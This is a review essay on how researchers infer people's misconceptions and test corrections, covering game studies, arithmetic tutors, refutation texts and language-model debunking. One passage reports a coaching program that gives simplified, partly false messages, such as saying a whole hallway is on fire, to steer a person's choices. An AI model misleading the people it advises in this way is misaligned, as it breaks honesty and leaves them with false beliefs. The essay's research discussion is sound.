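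The researchers counted a gap as corrected if SENSEI flagged the right rule and predicted the version of it that they had planted. The paper's abstract describes the resulting recall figure as SENSEI "successfully correcting 90% of student misconceptions", but the score doesn't depend on whether the player read or followed any advice. It measures how good the attributions were, not whether players changed their minds. Finding about 36 of 40 planted gaps from a single game each is a good result.

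Precision was much lower, as nearly half of the gaps SENSEI reported were not among those the researchers had planted. The players noticed, counting on average 1.90 helpful tips and 1.64 unhelpful ones. They didn't seem to mind much, and rated the advice 4.27 out of 5 for helpfulness and 2.27 out of 5 for annoyance.

The researchers could have made SENSEI more cautious by requiring a probability above 0.6 at two consecutive steps. In the Overcooked simulations, this raised precision from 0.646 to 0.807 and lowered recall from 0.828 to 0.760. An assistant that gives harmless tips can reasonably accept some false alarms to miss fewer gaps, but the cautious setting is better for finding out what a particular player believes.

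### Why players improved despite the wrong attributions

Wrong attributions did little harm because the messages they triggered gave players no reason to play worse. The researchers had written a fixed, true tip for each planted gap, such as "A TOMATO should be handled with care." If SENSEI wrongly concluded that a player didn't know this, she read something she already knew. If it flagged a rule outside the planted set, she read only that the system had detected a gap and could disclose nothing more.

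Suppose a player in group 1 gets three tips, about the tomato door, the dish door and the delicate tomatoes. She didn't know how to open the doors, but she was already careful with the tomatoes. In her second game she opens both doors, and her overlap with the expert rises. That improvement is no evidence for the false attribution about the tomatoes.

Showing every player all six tips would have found every planted gap, with a precision of one in three, and might have improved their play just as much. No group in the study got this treatment, so the overlap scores can't show that the diagnosis added anything. (Researchers who study arithmetic teaching have compared targeted and general correction directly.)

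One could test each attribution separately by looking only at the steps that the rule governs. If SENSEI correctly infers that a player doesn't know tomatoes are delicate, she should grab one carelessly in the first game and use the careful action in the second, and the tomato tip should not affect how she deals with doors. If she already knew, her handling of tomatoes should stay the same. The researchers recorded every player's moves in both games, so they could probably run this check on the existing data, but the paper reports only the overlap for whole plans.

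Practice could also explain the improvement, because all 20 players got advice and none repeated the game without it. They were new to the game, and most people would probably cook their second soup more efficiently than their first.

How much of the improvement practice could explain depends on what the player didn't know. In group 4, the real serving counter was disguised as an ordinary one, but any player who delivered her soup in the first game had already found it and didn't need the tip. Pressing "a" in front of a locked door is harder to discover by accident, and if a carelessly handled tomato shows no damage, a player might never learn to handle it differently. The group that lacked only facts about delicate items improved by 0.127, more than either group 1 or group 2. Practice therefore seems unlikely to have produced the whole improvement, but a fifth group without advice would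 have shown how much it did produce.

Players might also have followed the tips without changing their beliefs. The tomato tip also includes the instruction "Use the CAREFUL ACTION to pick up the tomato," which an obedient player will follow whatever she believes about tomatoes. The paper shows why this matters with the example of a novice cook who puts a raw egg in the microwave. Telling him to use a pot instead keeps this egg safe, but if he learns that pressure builds up inside a sealed shell, he will also know to pierce a potato. To test whether the tips changed players' beliefs, the study would have needed a new task where the same knowledge leads to different moves, but players only repeated the old one.

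### What withholding a fact does to a mind

Planting gaps gave the researchers partial ground truth for real people. They knew what they had told each player, but not what she had concluded from it.

Seven of the eight gaps in the table are missing information, and the eighth is a false belief about the serving counter. The researchers hid the real serving counter and coloured an ordinary counter to look like it, so that players would be wrong about where to take the soup. SENSEI identified nine of the ten gaps in group 4, so it must have found this one in at least four of the five players. The study's clearest evidence that the method can detect false beliefs in people therefore comes from only five players.

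Withholding a fact may still lead to a false belief. The players had learned to open unlocked doors by clicking, so a player whose click has no effect may decide that the door doesn't open. They also had a list of items that need care. If tomatoes were missing from it, a player had some reason to infer that tomatoes are sturdy. Another player might have had no opinion, and a third might have guessed correctly that tomatoes bruise. Nobody asked the players what they believed, so the same entry in the researchers' record may represent ignorance in one player, a false belief in another and a correct guess in a third.

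The record can also omit misconceptions that players really had. If a player misunderstood the tutorial and SENSEI noticed, the researchers would have counted this as a false alarm, because they hadn't planted the misunderstanding. The players' answers suggest that this didn't happen often. They found 46 per cent of the tips unhelpful, close to the 45 per cent of flags counted as wrong. This is only rough support, since a tip that reveals nothing is unhelpful even to a player with a gap in their knowledge.

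### A planted false belief in Minecraft

An earlier study planted a false belief in one member of every team. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, had teams of three search a collapsed office building in the video game Minecraft for injured people. The players could leave numbered markers near doorways for each other. Two of them got a legend that said marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim here". The third got a legend with these two meanings swapped. Nobody told the players that their legends might differ, so the third player would put down a 1 to call for help and her teammates would walk past. (They would be just as wrong about her markers as she was about theirs, but the study counts only her as having the false belief.)

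A program then had to work out which player had the odd legend from the victims that appeared on each player's screen and the markers that player placed. If a player sees an injured person and puts down a 1 a few seconds later, she probably has the odd legend. In tests on 52 missions, the program picked the right player 65 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Because it had to name one player and exactly one was mistaken, its precision and recall were both 65 per cent.

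Human observers judged another 12 missions. They scored 0.33, no better than chance, and the program scored 0.41, a difference of about one mission. Twelve missions are too few to show that the program is better than people, but the result suggests that a panel of observers would have been a poor standard for scoring these attributions.

Most of the program's mistakes came from players who hardly used the markers or used them for their own purposes. One player put down marker 2 to keep track of rooms with rubble to clear. There were no victims nearby, so the player seemed to think that 2 meant "no victim". A player could also put down the wrong marker by mistake and replace it at once. The program didn't allow for either of these alternatives to a false belief.

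The legends, like the instructions in the cooking game, are only a partial record of what players believe. The players talked over voice chat, so they could discover the mix-up and agree on one meaning. Soares and colleagues allowed for this by including an agreed team meaning in their model. They used only each team's first mission because an agreement would probably carry over to the next.

They didn't correct anybody, but they suggest that the program could step in once it is confident, which in one of their examples was about 200 seconds into the mission. This would be an unusually clean correction test. A message could tell the suspected player that her teammates use 1 for empty rooms and 2 for victims. If the attribution is right and she accepts the message, she should swap her use of markers 1 and 2 but keep using marker 3 as before, since it meant the same in both legends. If the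 program has picked the wrong player, the message tells her only what her own legend says, and she should not change how she uses the markers. Her behaviour would therefore reveal a wrong attribution, which the overlap score hid in the cooking game.

### Coaching with and without reasons

In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes delivered corrections to participants, many of whom paid no attention to them. Participants worked with a robot arm to fill a six-by-six board with coloured blocks in a variant of Sudoku. No colour could appear twice in the same row or touch itself, even diagonally. Before placing a block, the participant had to put it in a staging area and do a multiplication problem, which gave the robot time to give a correction.

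The robot's program attributed bad moves to a gap in the person's reward function, meaning her understanding of what the game rewards and penalises. It compared her moves with those of simulated players who each lacked part of the reward function, and looked for the part whose addition would help her most. When she was about to make the puzzle unsolvable, the robot warned her. It told some participants only that the move would lead to failure, and told others which rule they would end up breaking as well.

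Eight of the ten participants who heard only the warning ruined the game, compared with two of the ten who also heard the reason. If the reasons had made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance roughly one time in 40. The researchers had not predicted this gap. They had expected the unexplained warnings to slow people down, and they used the exit survey to find out why people had ignored them.

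People who had heard only the warning said they didn't trust it. Their move looked valid to them, and one wrote that the robot "did not give details regarding the wrong step". Of the two who failed despite hearing the reason, one said they were too absorbed in the game to take in the robot's message, and the other said they had started to think of the robot as a competitor. Going by these answers, the ten failures are better evidence of how people received the message than of whether the diagnosis was right.

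The successes don't confirm the diagnosis either. Before the game, the researchers taught everyone the rules and checked their understanding with one-move puzzles. A player who passed and then made a fatal move may have known the rule but failed to look far enough ahead. The robot's explanation would still help her, because the robot told her where the move would lead as well as which rule it would break. One participant reported learning "to think of moves ahead", which fits poor planning. Another said that the robot's input made them question their understanding of the game, which fits the robot's diagnosis better.

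SENSEI cannot attribute a player's mistakes to poor planning. In *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching*, Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025) explicitly assume, for a later version, that people choose badly because they have the wrong reward function, not because they plan badly or misunderstand how the environment works. SENSEI assumes nearly the opposite, that players know their goal but misunderstand how the task works. If a player grabs a tomato carelessly, SENSEI would infer that she doesn't know this damages it, while a reward coach would infer that she doesn't know damage is penalised. Telling her that rough handling bruises tomatoes and that bruised tomatoes lose points would correct either misunderstanding, so her improvement couldn't show which inference was right.

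The 2019 program could not attribute a false belief about rewards. It searched only for parts of the reward function that a person was missing, and Tabrez and colleagues note that it didn't cover rewards that a person wrongly believes exist.

The later version can give people false beliefs, because it looks for the simplest message that will produce the right behaviour, even if the message is not quite accurate. In one example, a person has to leave a burning building, and the program tells her that the central hallway is on fire, although only parts of it are. She takes the best route out, but she believes there are fires in several places where there are none.

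## Arithmetic tutors: correcting the diagnosed error or reteaching everything

The cooking-game study couldn't show whether its diagnoses helped, because no group of players simply got every tip. Education researchers have made that kind of comparison in school mathematics, where a diagnosis can also predict exactly what a pupil will write next.

Suppose a child works out 83 − 24 and writes 61 instead of 59. She may have been careless, or she may be following a rule of taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 4 − 3 = 1 in the units and 8 − 2 = 6 in the tens. If she follows this rule, she should answer 72 − 48 with 36 instead of 24. She should also get 68 − 25 right, because the smaller digit is already at the bottom of each column. These predictions are much more specific than "she will do better after some help", and a teacher can check them before correcting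 anything.

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built computer diagnosis on rules like this in the 1970s. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (1977), published a year before their best-known paper on the subject, they and their colleagues set out the main ideas and argued that children are good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

Whenever a column added up to ten or more, one boy wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. His teacher had thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic was random. Given a word problem that required 2975 + 1828, he set up the sum correctly on scratch paper but answered 3191. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication, working out 8 × 6 = 48 and writing down the 4. The teacher could have predicted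 this from knowing how he added, but not from assuming he was careless.

To find such rules automatically, Brown and colleagues broke each skill into small steps and gave the computer a correct version of each step and some faulty versions, which they called bugs. The program swaps in bugs, alone or in combination, until it reproduces the pupil's answers. Brown and VanLehn report that this program and its successor analysed thousands of students and produced an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs.

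Programs that diagnose subtraction errors failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed, according to *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992; this is a different Burton). Some of those children may have had bugs missing from the catalogue, and others may just have been making slips.

### When two faulty rules give the same answer

A child who answers 52 − 37 with 25 may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Or she may be borrowing a ten for the units, getting 12 − 7 = 5, and then forgetting to take the ten off the 5 in the next column. To tell these errors apart, the teacher needs a problem like 83 − 24, where the first error gives 61 and the second gives 69.

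Brown and colleagues turned this problem into a game called BUGGY, in which teachers set sums for a simulated pupil and try to work out its hidden bug. One team started from the answer 17 + 5 = 13. They guessed that when a column came to ten or more, the pupil added the two digits of the total, so 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. This guess also fitted the pupil's answers to the next two sums they tried, 18 + 6 and 43 + 79.

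The program then asked them to predict the pupil's answer to 21 + 39. Their rule gives 51, but the pupil answered 15, the sum of all four digits. That simpler rule also fits the earlier answers. Brown and colleagues remark that the results would probably have been disastrous if the team had stopped at their first guess and begun teaching.

The error behind a wrong answer can be even harder to identify in algebra. *Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities* (Moore and Sleeman, 1988) describes a tutoring program with six faulty methods on file that all give x = 17 for 7x = 5x + 17. PIXIE uses the pupil's intermediate steps to narrow the list, then shows her a worked version of her supposed mistake and asks whether she did something like it.

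But a pupil's "no" is weak evidence against the diagnosis, because pupils often said no when the program's version contained more detail than their own working. One pupil went straight from 7x = 6 to x = 7/6, and rejected a version that differed only by an extra line dividing both sides by 7.

Even when a program correctly identifies the rule behind a child's wrong answers, the child may not hold a false belief. A child who answers 83 − 24 with 61 may think that this is how subtraction works, or she may swap the digits because she has no idea what to do about 3 − 4. Nicolson (1992), in *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring*, favours something like the second explanation, calling this a beginner's error that comes from not knowing how to cope with a negative result. On that account, she doesn't know about borrowing and has improvised a way around the problem. Both explanations predict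 that she will answer 72 − 48 with 36, at least as long as she keeps swapping the digits.

### Naming the error or teaching the method again

PIXIE can respond to a mistake in two ways. Suppose a pupil solving 7x = 2 × 2 writes x = 4. In *model-based remediation*, the program first establishes that she divided only the left side by 7. It tells her that this is wrong and that she must divide both sides, then shows the correct working for the whole problem. In *reteaching*, it shows her the same working without mentioning her mistake.

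Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues (1989) compared these two approaches using human tutors in *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students*. According to Nicolson's description of their three studies, some tutors identified the type of error and explained why it was wrong, while others ignored the error and explained the correct procedure. Both groups did better than a control group that got no help, and neither did better than the other. Sleeman and colleagues concluded that for skills of this kind, conventional teaching software would be as effective as software that diagnoses errors.

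A school deciding whether to pay for diagnostic software could reasonably take that advice, although Nicolson's account doesn't give the number of pupils, and a tie between small groups can hide a real difference. The tie isn't evidence that the tutors' diagnoses were wrong, because reteaching includes the correction. A pupil who divides only one side of an equation will see both sides divided in the correct working, and if she notices her mistake, she can fix it without a diagnosis.

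The tie doesn't support the diagnoses either. If a tutor tells a pupil that she divided only one side when she had actually misread a number, he will usually still show her the correct method, and she may improve because of that. Her improvement is therefore weak evidence that she made the error he attributed to her.

### A tutor with the diagnosis switched off

Nicolson thought human tutors might have varied too much for the effect of diagnosis to show. His program, SUMIT, allowed a cleaner comparison because he could switch off its diagnostic messages and leave everything else running.

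He had built SUMIT with Margaret Nicolson, an experienced teacher, from a large collection of mistakes that children made while using an earlier version. The most common subtraction bug among them seemed to occur only on the computer. Children who had started to borrow got confused halfway through and subtracted the digits in the tens column instead of reducing the top digit. That error may have more to do with doing sums on a screen than with what children believe about subtraction, so a pencil-and-paper test is a useful check.

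A class of nine-year-olds at a Sheffield middle school took a written subtraction test. Nicolson ranked them by score and divided them into two matched groups, with 11 children in each according to his chart of individual results. Each child used SUMIT for two 30-minute sessions, with diagnosis on for one group and off for the other, and then took an equivalent written test.

| | Diagnosis on | Diagnosis off |
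|---|---|---|
| After an error | A short message about its likely cause | "Bad luck, please try again" |
| After three errors on a sum | The correct method | The correct method |
| Average gain in score | 0.75 standard deviations | 0.30 standard deviations |

A standard deviation measures how widely the children's original scores were spread, so a gain of 0.75 standard deviations is quite large for an hour of practice. But the gains did not differ statistically significantly between the groups. The number of bugs did fall significantly more in the group that got diagnoses (p < 0.05). That analysis left out children who had scored 29 or 30 out of 30 on the first test, since they had almost no room to improve.

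With groups this small, a few children can produce most of the difference. One child in the diagnostic group went from 5 out of 30 to 30 out of 30, which adds about 2.3 marks to the group's average gain. Nicolson acknowledges that only a few children account for the result, and that the program helped much more than its diagnoses did. The undergraduate who ran the sessions also knew which version each child was using. He did no direct teaching, but he did encourage the children, and he could have unintentionally encouraged one group more.

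Another problem with treating this as a test of diagnosis is that the diagnostic group may have done better because they got useful help sooner. If a child adding 37 and 58 forgets the 1 she carried, the diagnostic version reminds her to add it after her first mistake. That message identifies her error, but it also tells her what to do next. A child using the other version learns only that she was wrong, and normally has to make three errors before the program shows her the method. A fairer control would give the correct next step after every error, without trying to work out why the child had gone wrong.

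The bug count doesn't settle this either. Nicolson assigned every error on the written tests to a category. The count included errors that fitted none of the known bugs but left out simple arithmetic mistakes. A fall in the total therefore shows that children made fewer procedural errors, but not that they stopped making the particular errors SUMIT had diagnosed.

Nicolson suggests that diagnosis might have helped in his study but not in the earlier ones partly because SUMIT's messages were very short, while the algebra tutors' long explanations left less time for reteaching. If so, diagnosis may have helped in the earlier studies too, but the lost teaching time offset the gain. He also thinks diagnosis matters most for weaker pupils. A stronger pupil who makes a slip can often find it herself once she knows the answer is wrong, but a weaker pupil who is told only to "try again" may invent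 another wrong method.

These explanations are plausible, but the study was too small to test them. Three years later, Shute (1995) reviewed the field in *SMART* and called the evidence equivocal, because some studies had found no advantage in correcting diagnosed errors while others had found an advantage in more personalised help.

### Giving a child somebody else's correction

A better test of the diagnoses would give some children the correction for their own error and others the correction for an error they don't make. The observer would have to predict which errors would disappear.

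Suppose a program decides that Ana takes the smaller digit from the larger, and that Ben borrows a ten for the units but forgets to take it off the tens. The researchers write two short messages:

- **Swapping:** "Don't swap the digits. If the top one is too small, borrow a ten."
- **Borrowing:** "When you have borrowed a ten, take one off the next column."

If the diagnoses are right and the children accept what they read, the program can predict their answers to 72 − 48, which is 24:

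| | Before | After the swapping message | After the borrowing message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 36 | 24 or 34 | 36 |
| Ben | 34 | 34 | 24 |

The borrowing message shouldn't help Ana, who never borrows, and the swapping message shouldn't help Ben, who never swaps. Extra practice, encouragement and attention could improve both children's work, but they don't explain why each child should improve after one message and not the other.

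This design avoids the problem with reteaching because neither message contains the other's correction. The researchers would have to keep the messages narrow, because if each included a full worked example, Ana and Ben could both learn what they needed from either one.

The table also shows why total scores are a poor measure. After the swapping message, Ana may start borrowing but not know that she has to take the ten off the next column. She would then answer 34, making the same mistake as Ben. Her score on this sum wouldn't improve, but the change from 36 to 34 would be good evidence that the program was right about her original rule.

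With many children, the size of the effect would give a rough idea of how many diagnoses were right. Suppose a message about a child's real error removes it with probability a, and an irrelevant message removes it with probability b. If the program is right about a share d of the children, and both messages work equally well for the children it is wrong about, then

gap between matched and mismatched groups = d × (a − b)

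Suppose that 60 per cent of children lose the diagnosed error after getting the correction meant for them, and 20 per cent lose it after getting one meant for another child (invented numbers). The gap is 40 percentage points, and since a − b can't exceed 1, at least 40 per cent of the diagnoses must have been right, allowing for chance differences between the groups. A small gap would be harder to interpret, because the diagnoses could be wrong or the messages could be badly written.

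A child who gets advice about a mistake she doesn't make may also decide that the program is useless and stop reading. The mismatched group would then do worse for a reason unrelated to whether the diagnoses were right. A third group that gets no message would help detect this. If children with mismatched messages keep making their old errors at the same rate as children with no message, the irrelevant advice probably did no harm.

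As with the notice about the bridge, a successful correction wouldn't show whether Ana had a false belief or just didn't know about borrowing.

### Feedback from language models

Language models can comment on each student's work individually, so they can easily aim feedback at a diagnosed error. *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback* (2026) describes a system that predicts the type of error in students' written explanations and gives feedback while they are still working on a quiz question. Fewer than 10 per cent of students who had this help got the question wrong, a lower rate than among students without it. The comparison covered the same question over four consecutive semesters, so the students were different each time and the course may also have changed in other ways.

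The feedback worked even though the language models weren't very good at predicting the type of error. According to the paper, this is because the system also used expert-written feedback, which covered concepts students might lack or misunderstand, whatever error the model had predicted. A student whose error was misdiagnosed could therefore still get the correction she needed, as she could if everything were retaught, so the lower error rate doesn't confirm the diagnoses.

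Randomised trials avoid the problem of differences between semesters, but they also need the right comparison group. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reviews several trials of language-model feedback. In one, by Pankiewicz and Baker, all 248 programming students got the usual error messages, and half also got explanations from GPT-4o. Those students fixed their errors faster. But their help was both more extensive and more specific, so the trial can't show whether it mattered that the explanations were about their own errors. In one trial in the review, almost all of the benefit disappeared when the feedback stopped, which suggests that the students used it to fix their work without learning much from it.

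A study that compares targeted with generic feedback also has to check that the targeted messages are specific to each student's error. *Beyond Score Accuracy*, a 2026 study of assessment in higher education, found that language models mostly pointed out missing content and made generic suggestions. Between 4.8 and 7.4 per cent of their feedback identified a misconception, compared with 15 per cent of the feedback from human instructors. The instructors also wrote at least twice as much, so they had more room to explain what a student had misunderstood. If researchers compared this kind of language-model feedback with generic advice, they might find no difference because most students in both groups had received generic advice.

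## Refutation studies: does a corrected misconception stay corrected?

In the study by Sleeman and colleagues, some algebra tutors told pupils what they had done wrong, and others just retaught the correct method. Researchers have made a similar comparison with written texts, using many more people. A *refutation text* states a common misconception, says it is wrong, and then gives the correct account. Researchers usually compare it with an expository text, which explains the subject correctly without mentioning the misconception.

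Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, give an example of a refutation text about peregrine falcons. It first states that many people think the falcon is on the US government's list of endangered and threatened species, then says that this isn't true and that the last subspecies came off the list in 1999.

In a refutation text, the writer therefore attributes a false belief to readers in general, guessing what they get wrong and giving them all the same correction.

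### What the reading studies show about readers' beliefs

Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 people and found an average effect of g = 0.41 in favour of refutation texts. Here g is the difference between the average scores of people who read a refutation text and people who read something else, divided by the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 66 per cent of the other group.

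The true effect may be smaller, because journals are less likely to publish disappointing results. A standard adjustment for missing studies lowers the estimate to 0.28. Six of the comparisons came from dissertations and theses, and their average effect was 0.11, which could be due to chance.

Schroeder and Kucera counted only tests of factual learning. A larger analysis, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* by Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), also covers beliefs. It includes 76 studies and 10,265 people, and its estimates are similar. Of those studies, 75 measured whether readers accepted the correct account, and only ten measured whether they still accepted the false one. The second measure is more relevant to whether a false belief has gone, because a reader can learn the right answer and still find the wrong one plausible. In those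 ten studies, refutation texts reduced acceptance of the false account by about 0.38 standard deviations.

*A critical review of the refutation text literature* (Zengilowski and colleagues, 2021) listed several weaknesses in this research. According to Schroeder and Kucera, one was that studies often compare a single refutation text with a single expository text. Any difference between the two besides the refutation could explain the result. The expository text is often shorter because it leaves out the misconception and the statement that it is false. Refutation texts also tend to explain causes more fully. Readers may therefore learn more from them because the explanation is longer or clearer, whether or not they had the misconception.

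Length is probably not the main reason refutation texts work better. In 18 of Schroeder and Kucera's comparisons, the texts differed in length by less than 10 per cent, and the average effect was still 0.45. Danielson and colleagues found that the advantage was not reliably smaller in studies whose comparison texts presented both sides of a question without refuting either. But studies differ in many ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one feature of a text at a time.

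It is also unclear how many readers had the misconception to begin with. Danielson and colleagues analyzed 16 studies that screened out people whose beliefs were already highly accurate and 55 that included them. They expected a larger effect with screening, since everyone remaining would have something to learn. The effect was 0.36 with screening and 0.38 without it by one calculation, and 0.41 and 0.35 by another. Neither difference was statistically significant.

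Even this kind of screening doesn't exclude readers who have no view on the subject, and a refutation text could help them too. The average gain is therefore weak evidence that readers held the belief the text attributed to them.

Asking readers beforehand whether they hold the misconception would help, but the question may itself bring it to mind and make the correction more effective. Danielson and colleagues cite an unpublished experiment by Jin and colleagues in which only some readers took a pretest. The pretest helped readers, but refutation texts still worked better than expository ones.

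### Arguing with people about their strongest misconception

In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) first asked 375 adults, recruited online, to rate 16 false statements about psychology from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The statements included the claims that we use only 10 per cent of our brain's potential and that people learn best when information comes in their preferred learning style, such as visual or auditory. Everyone in the study had rated at least one statement above 50.

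Each participant then explained in writing why they believed the statement they had rated highest. Corbett and Tangen randomly assigned them to three groups of 125:

- One group discussed that statement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The model had the participant's rating and reasons, and instructions to challenge the belief with evidence over three rounds of conversation.
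- A second group had a neutral conversation of the same kind with the model, about healthcare, firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs.
- A third group read a textbook-style passage on the subject of their highest-rated statement.

Everyone rated the statements again straight afterwards. Average belief in the chosen statement was 50.68 in the group that discussed it with the AI, 61.47 in the textbook group and 85.88 in the neutral group. After adjusting for people's first ratings, Corbett and Tangen estimate that the AI's arguments lowered belief by about 37 points more than the neutral conversation and 10 points more than the passage.

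The group's average of 51 was close to undecided, but its standard deviation was 31.5 points, compared with 17 in the neutral group, so some people must have largely given up the belief while others kept most of it.

The effect was also narrow. Average belief in the other 15 statements fell by about two points in every group. Corbett and Tangen had hoped that people would become more sceptical in general, as they did in an earlier experiment with AI conversations about conspiracy theories. But the narrow effect is encouraging for a correction test, because if people had just lowered their ratings to please the researchers, their ratings of the other statements should have fallen further. Those ratings did start lower, however, so they had less room to fall.

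The comparison with the textbook passages is less informative, because the 10-point advantage doesn't show that a conversation works better than a proper refutation text. Corbett and Tangen had a language model write the passages with instructions to address each misconception indirectly, without mentioning or refuting it, although they describe them in the abstract as "generic textbook-style refutation". The output didn't always follow these instructions, and the passage on the 10 per cent claim ends with a statement that the claim is a myth.

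It also doesn't show that knowing people's reasons helped the AI, because the conversation was interactive and more direct as well. Researchers could test this by giving some people arguments prepared for someone with different reasons, like the mismatched corrections proposed for Ana and Ben.

### Why belief also fell in the neutral group

Corbett and Tangen repeated the survey after 10 days and again after two months. These are the average ratings of the chosen statement among people who completed all four surveys:

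| Group | Before | Straight after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation about the misconception | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Neutral AI conversation | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

Nobody in the neutral group had discussed the misconception, but their average belief in it fell by almost 14 points over two months. At least part of this drop is probably *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones.

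A rating depends partly on a person's settled view and partly on chance, such as what she read that morning. If researchers choose the highest of her 16 ratings, they are likely to get one that chance pushed up. When she rates the statement again, chance may push the rating either way. Ratings chosen this way will therefore fall on average even if nobody's settled view has changed.

If ratings are about equally spread out on both occasions, a rough formula for the size of the fall is

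expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

Here the average is the statement's mean rating across all participants, and r is the correlation between people's first and second ratings. In Corbett and Tangen's pilot study, r was about 0.73 over 10 days. The average rating for the 10 per cent claim was 46, so someone who first rated it 90 would be expected to rate it 46 + 0.73 × 44, or about 78, the second time, a drop of 12 points without any correction.

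The fall expected from regression is much smaller for a statement that most people believe. The average rating for the claim about learning styles was 85, so someone who first rates it 90 should drop only about one point. Many participants probably gave that statement their highest rating, which suggests that regression doesn't explain the whole fall in the neutral group. Some people may also have looked the statements up after the survey.

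The neutral group's ratings fell by less than four points straight after the conversation, perhaps because people remembered their earlier answers. Most of the fall came later. Regression to the mean may also partly explain Graham's finding that people who had been completely certain of a falsehood became less certain without being corrected.

Random assignment solves this problem for averages. Corbett and Tangen chose the statement in the same way for everyone, so regression and later reading should affect all three groups about equally. At two months, belief in the first group was 34 points below where it started. By comparing this group with the neutral group, researchers can attribute about 20 points of the drop to the AI's arguments. Without the neutral group, they might attribute all of it to the arguments.

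An observer with only one person to correct can't make that comparison. Suppose a tutoring program finds the misconception that a student rates highest, shows her a correction and asks again a week later. Her rating will probably be lower even if she never read the correction. One remedy is to have her rate the statement twice before correcting it and use the second rating as the starting point. Chance is less likely to have inflated the second rating, because the program didn't use it to choose the statement.

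### How much of the effect lasted

The adjusted difference between the AI's arguments and the neutral conversation was about 37 points at first, 29 after 10 days and 20 after two months. For the textbook passage, the differences from the neutral group were 27, 17 and 12 points. So after two months, the AI's arguments retained a little over half of their initial effect, and the passage retained a little under half.

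About two-thirds of the narrowing between the two groups came from people who had received no correction. Between the second survey and the last, average belief fell by 10 points in the neutral group and rose by about five among people who had argued with the AI. Only that rise could reflect people going back to their old beliefs.

The study was too small to show whether the AI's advantage over the textbook passage was still there after two months. Corbett and Tangen conclude that it had diminished, because the difference was no longer statistically significant. But the gap between the two groups' averages had hardly changed, from 9.9 points straight afterwards to 9.4 at two months. The adjusted estimate at two months was 8.1 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 17 points in the AI's favour to one point in the passage's.

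The evidence on refutation texts is also thin beyond a month. Schroeder and Kucera found average effects of 0.39 on the same day, 0.38 within a week and 0.43 within a month. These averages come from different studies, so they don't show that the same readers kept what they had learned. Only two comparisons, with 164 people between them, tested readers after more than a month.

Danielson and colleagues describe individual studies with conflicting results. In one, a text corrected myths about autism among teachers, speech pathologists and other professionals, but the effect had faded by a later test. In another, the advantage remained six months after instruction.

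People may remember a correction better if they work it out themselves. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, summarises a study by McLaren and colleagues of middle-school pupils learning decimals. These pupils often think that a number with more digits must be larger, so that 0.34 is more than 0.9. Some pupils explained and corrected wrong answers based on mistakes like this, while others just solved the problems. Those who corrected wrong answers did better on a delayed test.

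### Remembering a correction but reasoning from the mistake

The *continued influence effect* occurs when people continue to rely on a claim in their reasoning after learning that it was false. Johnson and Seifert studied this in a classic experiment, published in 1994 as *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*:

1. Participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire.
2. One report said that there had been cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet.
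3. A later report corrected this and said that the closet had been empty.
4. After reading all the reports, participants answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the explosions. They also answered a question about the correction.

Most participants remembered the correction, but many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire.

Some of these people may have remembered the correction without accepting it, and doubted that the closet was really empty. Others may have accepted it but had no other explanation for the explosions. Johnson and Seifert found that people relied less on the paint and gas if the correction also gave them another cause for the fire. Refutation texts have a similar advantage because they replace the mistaken account with a correct one. If the driver saw barriers on the bridge last week, a notice saying the bridge is open might work better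 with an explanation that the barriers were for a race.

The Knowledge Revision Components framework, which both reviews of refutation texts discuss, is one theory of why this happens. It assumes that information in long-term memory stays there, and that reading about a subject can bring it back to mind. A correction therefore leaves the misconception in memory but makes the correct answer more likely to come to mind instead. If this is right, someone could sincerely accept a correction on Monday and still reason from the old belief on Friday.

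Experiments reported in *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* fit this theory. When people read a refutation text and soon afterwards another text that drew on the same knowledge, the misconception interfered less with their reading. When more time passed between the two texts, people could no longer apply what they had learned. Their questionnaire answers suggested that the refutation text had corrected the misconception, so the difficulty seems to have been in using the correction later.

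### When to look, and what to measure

The prediction that the driver will cross the bridge needs a fifth condition, that the corrected belief comes to mind when she chooses her route. She may read the notice at breakfast and accept it, then turn off at the junction that evening because she thinks of the bridge as closed. An observer who sees her on the long road might wrongly conclude that she never held the false belief or that she distrusted the notice.

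The navigation system could repeat the notice just before the junction. If she crosses the bridge only when reminded, she probably accepts that it is open but tends to forget. As with the beeping notice, though, drivers who take the long road for other reasons might also obey the reminder.

If she crosses for a week and then returns to the long road, the attribution may still have been correct. She may have gone back to the old belief, or she may have discovered that she dislikes the bridge. The observer should decide beforehand when to check for a change. An early check is more likely to detect a change before it fades, but it may also count people who are just going along with what they have read. A later check makes a control group more important.

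Most of these studies measured ratings and test answers, not what people did. Corbett and Tangen didn't record whether anyone behaved differently after giving up a belief about psychology. Danielson and colleagues found only seven studies that measured attitudes, and the average effect in those studies was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

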